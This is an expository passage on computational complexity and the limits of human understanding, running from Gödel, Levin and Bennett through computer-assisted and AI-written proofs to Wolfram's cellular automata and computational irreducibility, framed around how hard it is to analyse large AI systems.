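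The logician Kurt Gödel had noticed the gap between finding and checking in 1956, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann that Aaronson discusses. Gödel asked how hard it is to determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The question is decidable, because a computer could try every string of that length. But if each symbol is a single bit and n is 1,000, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished. Gödel saw that if a method existed whose number of steps grew only as n or n², machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

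Even without such a method, it helps to be able to check an answer once someone has found it. The busy beaver volunteers worked for about two years on a proof that Coq checks in 45 minutes. Similarly, somebody who finds an input that makes a language model give instructions for a weapon can prove it by running the model on that input. But a proof that no such input exists would have to cover every input, and it might be too long for anyone to write down or check.

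### Finite complexity and tractable complexity

A finite description doesn't make every question about a system tractable. A question is tractable if some method can answer it for every system it covers, in time polynomial in the length of the system's description. Unlike finite complexity, tractability is a property of a question about a system, so the same system can be easy to analyse in one respect and hard in another.

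Any combination of length and difficulty is possible:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Does the Collatz program without "3 *" finish for every starting number? | What does Timed Contrary print for a given text of 1,000 bits? |
| Long description | What is this person's number in a telephone directory with a million entries? | In a list of 1,000 random 300-digit numbers, do any add up to a given total? |

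We can prove that the question about Timed Contrary is hard, but for the list of random numbers, we know only that nobody has found a method that finishes in a reasonable time.

Aaronson gives a mathematical example of a description that is complete but of little use. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1" picks out exactly one number, and a short program would eventually print it, but naming it this way would not have broken the record. Aaronson's explanation is that we can print the digits of 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1 in time proportional to how many there are, but we have no comparably fast method that is guaranteed to find the next prime. On this view, knowing a number means having an efficient way to produce it.

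Aaronson also uses a lookup table to show how little finiteness guarantees. People decide whether they are talking to a conscious being after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at no more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits. A table could list every conversation up to that length and what a particular person would say next. A computer that only looked up replies in the table could hold any such conversation as well as that person. The table would be finite, but far too large to fit in the observable universe. He concludes that if something prevents computers from imitating people, it must involve the resources they need rather than what is computable.

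*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) replies that a table merely uses enough memory to reduce the computing to a minimum. That is true, and trading memory for computing time can change whether a question about an AI system counts as tractable. For example, a table for the 1,000-token language model from the discussion of Rice's theorem would list the model's response to each of the 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs. To find out whether any input produces a particular response, one would read the table once. The time this takes is proportional to the table's length, so the question is tractable by the definition, although nobody could ever build or read the table. Trying every input on the model takes as many steps, but the model fits on a few disks, so the number of steps is astronomical compared with the length of its description.

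A neural network is therefore an extremely compressed version of its own table of responses. Most tables of that size have no short description, by the same counting argument that applies to strings. A table that a network can reproduce must be very regular, and someone who understood its regularities might be able to answer questions about all the rows without reading them. But the file's small size doesn't guarantee that people can find these regularities, or that they would be simple enough to use.

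### Measures that combine size and time

Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, combined the two measures in the 1970s. Levin's complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log<sub>2</sub> t : p prints x within t steps }.

The logarithm suits a search for the program, because one more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the allowed running time doubles the work of trying each one. A search that divides its time accordingly finds a program for x in roughly 2<sup>Kt(x)</sup> steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that contains x and prints it sets an upper limit, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time could do better.

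But the logarithm can also give slow programs low scores. A 300-bit program that runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps scores only 400, while a program that immediately prints a million stored bits scores over a million. The first would take a very fast computer 40,000 years to run, so a low value of Kt doesn't mean that anyone can use the description.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he presented in full in 1988, keeps the running time separate. Bennett first considered defining the depth of a string as the running time of its shortest program, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts. This definition is fragile because a program a few bits longer might be enormously faster. He therefore next defined depth as the running time of the fastest program at most s bits longer than the shortest, where s is a chosen margin.

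A deep object has a short description, but producing the object from that description requires a long computation. A string of a million 1s is shallow because its short program is also fast. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) notes that a random string is shallow too, since its shortest program contains the string and just copies it out. The digits of π are deeper, according to *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), because computing them from a short program takes a noticeable amount of time.

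Bennett also proved a slow-growth law, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) quotes from his paper: no deterministic process can quickly produce a deep object from a shallow one. A deep object must therefore have a long history of computation behind it.

Depth helps to explain why a short description may not be useful. Lillicrap and Kording observe that nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging positions in Go. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, such rules are easy to write, because a short program could evaluate any position perfectly by playing out every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice. A more realistic example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned to play Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. With a fixed source of random numbers, its training code and the rules of the game would be a fairly short description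 of its tens of millions of learned parameters. Someone who had this description would still need to repeat the training to obtain the parameters, which would not by themselves explain how the network judges a position.

Nobody knows the logical depth of any large network's parameters. Mistral spent two months training Large 4, but there might be a much faster way to produce the same file, in which case the file would be shallow. Depth is also uncomputable, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes, so no general procedure can determine it.

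### What is still unproved

Almost everything people believe about NP-complete problems depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't help prove it, because the theorem compares different amounts of time on the same kind of machine and doesn't compare finding a solution with checking one. Aaronson reports that nearly all specialists assume the classes differ and considers this reasonable.

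Such assumptions can be uncertain. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three letters in each condition, and holds that for some fixed c greater than 1, every method needs at least c<sup>n</sup> steps for the hardest lists with n letters. Researchers rely on this hypothesis for many estimates of how hard other problems are. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

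Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The running time is still not polynomial, so the result leaves P versus NP open, as the Czech site Root.cz explains in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* ("OpenAI has published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis"). Anthropic and OpenAI both used the proof checker Lean to verify their results, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams began organising an independent review. Even if the refutation is correct, it has no practical use yet. Voss reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every combination only for problems with more than 10<sup>10000</sup> letters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

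The proof may be hard for people to follow. Anthropic's page for the paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain their thinking.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a conjecture closer to P ≠ NP. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979 that certain formulas can't be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic said in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Even a correct proof wouldn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate 0s and 1s in ways that Valiant's calculations don't allow, as Naru News explains in *What is the VP ≠ VNP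 conjecture* (2026). But Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* ("OpenAI and Anthropic have presented proofs of the 47-year-old hypothesis VP ≠ VNP").

A proof that P and NP differ would not show how hard typical cases are, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instance of each size. Engineers routinely solve SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables when they check computer chip designs, because those problems have a structure that the programs exploit. The simplex method, which companies have used since the late 1940s to plan production and transport, needs exponentially many steps on instances that mathematicians built to be hard for it, but it is usually fast on real ones. Cryptographers need problems that are hard nearly every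 time, because a code is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break. P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that any such problems exist.

These theorems also describe how the computing resources needed grow with size, whereas a particular AI system has one size. For any single yes-or-no question about Large 4, either `print "yes"` or `print "no"` is a correct program that finishes at once, but we don't know which. The same difficulty applies to Aaronson's lookup table, since human conversations have a limited length. He replies that he wants to know whether the resources needed to imitate a person grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation. For neural networks, a proof of NP-completeness would mean that, unless P = NP, no method is fast for every network of every size. Engineers might still find a method that is fast on the networks they actually train.

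## 1976 onward: what people can understand with tools and time

Even if someone finds a fast way to answer a question about a network, people may be unable to follow how it reaches the answer. Mathematicians have faced this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours (the four colour theorem).

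### A proof that nobody can read

The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken looked for a list of arrangements of neighbouring countries, at least one of which must appear in this smallest map. They then had to show that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

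People can do the first half with a scoring system, and Appel and Haken give a simple example in their own account. It relies on a proof from 1879 that every country in the smallest map has at least five neighbours. Give each country 6 − k points, where k is the number of its neighbours. The points always add up to 12. Then let each country with five neighbours give a fifth of a point to each neighbour that has seven or more:

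- A country with five neighbours starts with 1 point and keeps some of it only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours.
- A country with six neighbours starts and ends with 0.
- A country with seven neighbours starts with −1. It gets above 0 only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts with −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays below 0, as does any country with more.

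The total is still 12, so some country has a positive score. Therefore the map must contain a country with five neighbours that borders another with five or six. This short argument applies to infinitely many possible maps.

But nobody can rule out those two arrangements, so Appel and Haken needed a longer list of larger ones. Their final proof used 1,482 arrangements and 1,200 hours of computer time. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives the number of cases as 1,834, and notes that people still had no proof they could check without a computer. Appel and Haken thought that a person could check the scoring half in a couple of months, but that checking the other half by hand was virtually impossible. The journal's referees checked that other half with their own program.

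In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem was a new kind of mathematical knowledge. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditional proofs are convincing, can be formalised, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can read through and check them. The four colour proof isn't surveyable. Mathematicians accept it because they trust computers, and this trust rests on experience of how the machines behave, much like a chemist's trust in a thermometer. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment.

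Paul Teller replied that an argument doesn't become a different kind of thing because nobody can follow it, and noted that he couldn't follow some of his colleagues' proofs either. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that people who calculate by hand also rely on experience, since they trust their memory and their pencil. The history of the proof supports this point. In the 1980s, Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the half that Appel and Haken had done by hand, which they then repaired.

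These replies defend the claim that people know the theorem is true, but people also want to know why it is true. Secco and Pereira use a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check every step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. People have only global surveyability of the four colour proof, because they understand its plan but leave the cases to a computer.

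### Two hundred terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) relies far more on a computer. The problem is whether one can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5. The paper proves that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

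There are about 10<sup>2355</sup> ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups. A program avoided checking most of them by splitting the problem into a million subproblems and deducing which other placements each choice forced. It took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Someone who read ten characters a second would need more than 600,000 years to finish it. Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information".

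People can nevertheless understand the last step. In every successful division up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But

5,180<sup>2</sup> + 5,865<sup>2</sup> = 625<sup>2</sup> + 7,800<sup>2</sup> = 7,825<sup>2</sup>,

so 7,825 completes a triple whichever group it joins. This explains why 7,825 doesn't fit, but not why those four numbers always have to be where they are. For that, people have only the million subproblems. Heule and colleagues don't know whether a proof that people could read exists, or whether the enormous list of cases is the best there is.

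They do know that the proof is correct, much as they do with the machine-checked busy beaver proof. The program that translated the problem into logic is 19 lines long, so people can check it themselves. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a second team rebuilt the proof and checked it with a program that had itself been proved correct, which took 2,608 processor-days. *Annals of Mathematics* now uses "surveyable" in a correspondingly weaker sense. Its editors require that an interested person can readily check that the code does essentially what its authors claim, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

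### Seven hundred manuscripts

People devised the plan for these two proofs, and computers did the routine part. An unreleased model wrote most of the 722 manuscripts, on 372 problems, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026, "OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions"). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

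Experts had trouble reading some of the rest. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

Some of the difficulty of reading AI-written proofs may come from bad writing rather than hard mathematics. Mathematicians shorten a proof by proving an intermediate result once and then citing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared formal proofs with versions that write out such results in full each time they are used. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, while those in mathlib, a large Lean library by human mathematicians, achieved 73%. For proofs that called no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. The AI's proofs could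 therefore be made more compact without any new idea. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao calls the record of AI tools at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed" but expects them to improve considerably if AI progress continues.

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code often sets stronger conditions than the paper does, so it doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If he is right, the solution has been verified only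 in code that mathematicians can hardly read.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicist Peter Woit complains that experts' assessments of the main part of OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, mostly check that the Lean code matches the claims. That is a sensible way to find out whether a result is true. Engineers might one day get the same kind of proof about an AI system and learn that the system never produces a certain output, but not learn why.

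### Deutsch's universal explainers

People who can't yet follow a proof may learn to. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. This is the best support available for the premise that people can in principle understand anything finite and open to inspection. The part of his case that rests on computation goes roughly as follows:

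1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that any other physical system can.
2. Minds are physical, so whatever a mind does when it understands something is a computation.
3. People can carry out any computation too, because paper and machines can supply the memory and speed they lack.
4. Therefore people can understand anything that any other mind can understand.

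The first premise is widely accepted, and the second is a common view among scientists, though some philosophers reject it. The problem is the step from the third line to the fourth. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook in English. The man carries out the computation but doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Likewise, a person who calculated one of Large 4's tokens by hand would carry out every step without necessarily learning anything about why the model produced it. Someone who simulated a superhuman mind with pencil and paper might not understand, even if the simulated mind did.

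Deutsch thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, not by following instructions, and he sees no reason why this process should stop working at some level of difficulty. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah, yet people have explained quasars. He thinks that claiming some things are beyond human explanation amounts to appealing to magic.

The record is impressive, but it is a different kind of evidence from a theorem about computers. Nobody has proved that every process for creating explanations can reach the same explanations. Human understanding could also have limits without anything supernatural being involved, since something could have a good explanation that only another kind of mind could grasp.

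Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion applies only to things that have an explanation, and a list of every detail doesn't count as one. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he argued that understanding grows when a deeper theory replaces many separate facts, so that people need to remember less as they understand more. That describes the plan of the four colour proof well, but nobody knows whether a deeper theory exists for the million subproblems in the Pythagorean proof. A large network may resemble either case, or a mixture of the two. Deutsch also puts no limit on how long an explanation may take to find, whereas the engineers who run an AI system need one before they replace the system.

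### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A rat will never understand what an electron is, however long it lives, and McGinn sees no reason to think human minds are free of such limits.

McGinn's main example is consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, but they can't introspect on their brains, and observing a brain never reveals an experience. He concludes that they cannot form the concept that would connect the two. He thinks the connection is part of nature and that a different mind might find it simple.

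Daniel Dennett replied that the comparison with animals fails. A rat isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas people can state the problems that are supposed to be closed to them. This weakens McGinn's case without refuting it, since people may be able to ask a question without being able to grasp the answer. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that McGinn's supporters confuse being unable to picture something with being unable to form a theory of it. People can't picture what quantum mechanics describes, but with mathematics they can state the theory, test it and use it to design lasers.

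McGinn's argument about consciousness doesn't carry over to neural networks, because people can observe every part of a network and already have the concepts of addition and multiplication. A network could still rely on patterns people have no concept for. A little evidence suggests that people can learn some of them. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted unfamiliar patterns of play from the chess version of AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters then solved more positions of the same kind than before. But they were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected patterns that seemed teachable.

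### About four things at once

In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping what they had to remember, and estimated that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. George Miller's 1956 estimate was seven.

The limit affects reasoning as well as memory. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five, participants did no better than chance. A single unit in a large language model typically combines thousands of numbers.

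But people can remember a group of things as a single item, which psychologists call a chunk. In a 1980 study, a student practised for more than 230 hours and increased the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 79, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times, which he knew well as a runner. His memory for letters stayed at about six. Chess masters can similarly reconstruct most of a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that they did hardly better than beginners when the pieces were placed at random.

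Chunking is a form of compression, so it works only on material with some regularity, and only for people who have learned that regularity. No amount of practice would let someone compress the record of a million coin tosses into a short description.

Notation extends the limit in another way. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but with paper they need to think about only a couple of digits at a time. Algebra also lets them reason about infinitely many numbers at once. If they write an odd number as 2k + 1, they can see that adding 1 gives 2(k + 1) and that halving this gives k + 1, which lets them prove that the easier of the two nine-line programs always finishes. The letter k can stand for every case because every case has the same form. Nobody has found a form shared by the million cases in the Pythagorean proof, so nobody can use a letter to cover them all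 in this way.

### Understanding shared among many people

No single person understands a modern airliner in detail. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and the engineers who know the engines may know little about the radar. The core of the Linux operating system has more than 40 million lines of code, and thousands of people maintain it. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He argued that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or sometimes only a group knows them.

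Together, the engineers have the full description of the airliner or operating system, and they can find out what it does in one situation by running it or testing it in flight. They can also answer some questions about all situations. Engineers who bend a wing to one and a half times the greatest load it should meet in service also learn how it handles smaller loads of the same kind. They can rarely generalize this way from software tests, because a program can work on one input and fail on the next. In 2009, however, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, always behaves as its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and nobody has produced one for the whole of Linux.

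Whether the group has a short enough explanation depends on how well the system divides into parts. An engineer who works on the landing gear needs a detailed explanation of the landing gear but only a short summary of the parts it connects to. A system can then have millions of parts without causing difficulty, provided the summaries are right. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX described software that could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees. Some of the regulator's engineers were still relying on the lower figure, though some people at Boeing knew the higher one. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

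Boeing's engineers could split up the work of understanding the aircraft because they had first divided it into parts with separate jobs. Engineers don't assign jobs to the parts of a neural network, so someone has to find out which parts do what before anyone can write the short summaries. There may also be no way to divide the network into parts that short summaries could describe accurately.

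## 1985 to 2022: computational irreducibility

A system's behavior can be hard to predict even when its parts are all identical and simple enough to understand in a minute. In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many such systems cannot be predicted with much less computation than they carry out themselves. He called this computational irreducibility and made it a central idea of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

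Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the new colour for each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing black as 1 and white as 0 and reading the eight new colours as a binary number:

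| Old colours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Drawing each new row under the last one produces a pattern. These are the first five rows of rules 90 and 30, starting from a single black cell:

```
Rule 90        Rule 30

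....#....      ....#....
...#.#...      ...###...
..#...#..      ..##..#..
.#.#.#.#.      .##.####.
#.......#      ##..#...#
```

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Pascal's triangle starts with a single 1, and each number below is the sum of the two numbers diagonally above it. The sum of two whole numbers is odd if exactly one of them is odd, so if rule 90 starts from a single black cell, its black cells match the positions of the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

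Mathematicians call these numbers binomial coefficients and have a formula for them. Counting from 0, entry k in row n is C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!). After t steps, therefore, the cell i places to the right of the centre is black exactly when

C(t, (t + i)/2) is odd.

If t + i is an odd number, the triangle has no entry there and the cell is white.

Suppose somebody wants to know the colour of the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre after a million steps. Here k is (1,000,000 + 48,576)/2 = 524,288. The coefficient has about 300,000 digits, but nobody has to calculate it. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas found that C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one:

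```
n = 1,000,000    11110100001001000000
k =   524,288    10000000000000000000
k =   524,289    10000000000000000001
```

In binary, the only 1 in 524,288 is in the first place, where 1,000,000 also has a 1, so the cell is black. The cell two places further right has k = 524,289, which ends in a 1 where 1,000,000 has a 0, so that cell is white. Comparing 20 digits gives a cell's color without filling in a triangle of about a trillion cells.

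The shortcut also works for other starting rows. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. After a million steps, a cell's colour depends on only 128 of the roughly two million starting cells within a million places of it. Rule 90 still produces a random-looking pattern from a random starting row, and *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives it as an example of the random class in Wolfram's classification of automata. So a random-looking pattern is weak evidence that a rule has no shortcut.

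### Rule 30 has no known shortcut

Rule 30 is almost as simple. If p, q and r are the old colours of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the cell becomes black when p + q + r + qr is odd. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, points out that without the product qr, this would be rule 150, which has a shortcut much like rule 90's.

Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about the centre column, which lists the colours that the starting cell takes over time. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

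- Does the column go on for ever without starting to repeat?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of computation?

In November 2026, MathWorld's *Rule 30* still recorded no solution to any of them.

The column doesn't start to repeat in its first billion steps. In *Center column*, a note to his 2002 book, Wolfram wrote that he would be amazed if it ever did. But a column's early behaviour may not continue, and he also found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least the next million.

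In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of rule 30 can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that the new colour of a cell and the old colours of that cell and its right neighbour determine the old colour of its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left.

Suppose two adjacent columns repeated every p steps from step T onward. Every column to their left would then do the same. A column more than T + p places to the left of the starting cell is still white at step T + p, so it would stay white forever. But the pattern spreads one cell to the left at every step and eventually reaches that column, which is a contradiction. The same idea works for columns that aren't adjacent.

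Nobody knows how to extend this argument to a single column. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, rules out the simplest kind of repetition, showing that no column settles permanently on one colour if rule 30 starts from any finite number of black cells. The preprint leaves open whether a column could eventually alternate between black and white or repeat a longer pattern.

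Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that, from a random starting row, every cell has a probability of exactly one half of being black at every step. The left neighbour's colour acts like a fair coin toss that determines whether the result is reversed. But the proof doesn't apply when the pattern starts from a single black cell, because that starting row isn't random.

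Wolfram's question about computing time is the one that concerns irreducibility. Running the rule to find the nth cell means updating about n<sup>2</sup>/2 cells, or half a trillion for the millionth. If the answer to his question is yes, no method can find the millionth cell in far fewer than a million steps, but a method could still be 500,000 times faster than running the rule cell by cell.

Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no method as fast as rule 90's. Wolfram explains that mathematicians can rarely prove that a particular problem needs a lot of computation, and that most of the minimum times they have proved are only the time it takes to read the question. He strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, because he has tried many statistical tests, as well as neural networks, without finding any regularity in the column that would help to predict it.

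Later discoveries can overturn evidence of this kind. The digits of π also look random, and until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth binary digit without the earlier ones, though the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

Limiting the number of cells guarantees that rule 30's pattern eventually repeats, but doesn't make the pattern easy to predict. A ring of n cells has only 2<sup>n</sup> possible rows, so the rule must at some point return to an earlier one. In Wolfram's measurements on small rings, the cycle length grew roughly as 2<sup>0.63n</sup>. If that growth continues, a ring of 100 cells has a cycle of about 10<sup>19</sup> steps.

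### Rule 110 can run any program

Mathematicians have proved more about rule 110, because it produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that, given the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer program can, which makes rule 110 universal. By Turing's theorem, some questions about its long-term behaviour are therefore undecidable.

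Universality alone reveals little about how hard it is to predict a given number of steps. Cook's construction needed exponentially more steps than the program it simulated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction that needs only polynomially more. This let them prove that predicting rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete, meaning that the problem is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

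Some problems in P can be solved much faster with many processors. One processor needs 999,999 additions to add a million numbers. Half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Most specialists assume that some problems in P don't allow a speed-up like this, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no P-complete problem allows it, so even a very large number of processors can't predict rule 110 for every starting row in a tiny number of rounds.

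The result doesn't exclude smaller gains, such as a method that predicts a million steps in a thousand rounds or one that is fast for most starting rows.

Part of Wolfram's claim doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Because rule 110 can run any program with only a polynomial slowdown, it can run Timed Contrary, the program from the time hierarchy theorem that has no large shortcut. So no method can predict rule 110 from every starting row as quickly as Lucas's test predicts rule 90. This result again concerns the hardest starting rows, which somebody would have to construct for the purpose.

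### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram extends irreducibility far beyond rule 110 with his principle of computational equivalence. It holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process, including a computer or a human brain. If so, people who try to predict such a process have no more computing power than the process itself, and he concludes that they generally can't work out its result before the process produces it.

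The principle is a conjecture. Researchers have proved only a few of the 256 elementary rules to be universal, and Wolfram acknowledges that there is no obvious way to prove that even rule 30 is universal. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that extending the principle to natural processes is also open to objection.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't directly imply irreducibility. Two universal systems can compute the same things, but one may need exponentially more steps than the other, as Cook's construction did. A universal system can also be easy to predict from some starting rows. For example, if every cell starts white, rule 110 leaves every cell white for ever. Wolfram points out that universality means only that suitable starting rows exist, so proving that rule 30 is universal wouldn't determine how hard its centre column is to compute.

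### What counts as a shortcut?

In his 2002 book, Wolfram described an irreducible system as one that people can predict only by doing as many steps of computation as the system does. Rule 30 can't literally fit this description. The colour of a cell two rows down depends on five cells, so a table with 32 entries lets anyone run the rule two rows at a time, and larger tables cover more rows. Hartmanis and Stearns had already shown that people can also always speed up a Turing machine by a fixed factor.

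*Explaining Emergence* (2023) raises a related problem. A method might technically predict the outcome without following the system's own steps, yet go through steps that are almost the same, so it would hardly be a shortcut.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a formal definition that deals with both problems in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. It applies to any process with a series of results f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, such as the rows of an automaton. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's simplified version, computing f(n) one result after another is irreducible if two conditions hold:

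1. No other method computes f(n) in a time that grows more slowly with n.
2. Every other method also goes through n − 1 intermediate results, each close enough to the true one that a very short calculation turns it into f(1), f(2) and so on.

Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if people can't reach the nth state without following nearly the same path as the simulation, then no computation of that state is faster than the simulation. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) later refined "following nearly the same path" in terms of machines that compute all the values in order and other machines that approximate them.

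Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the definition with bacteria that divide in two once per generation. A program that counts every division separately needs over a billion additions to find the number of bacteria after 30 generations. A faster program doubles the total 30 times. If these were the only possible programs, doubling would be irreducible, because the slower program also goes through the total for each generation. But a third program can compute 2<sup>30</sup> in seven multiplications by starting with 2, squaring four times in a row, and multiplying the four results together, which skips most of the generations.

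Showing that a process is irreducible therefore requires ruling out every possible faster program, including those nobody has thought of. The definition doesn't make this easier. Nobody has proved that rule 30's centre column satisfies the definition, and such a proof would answer Wolfram's question about computing time.

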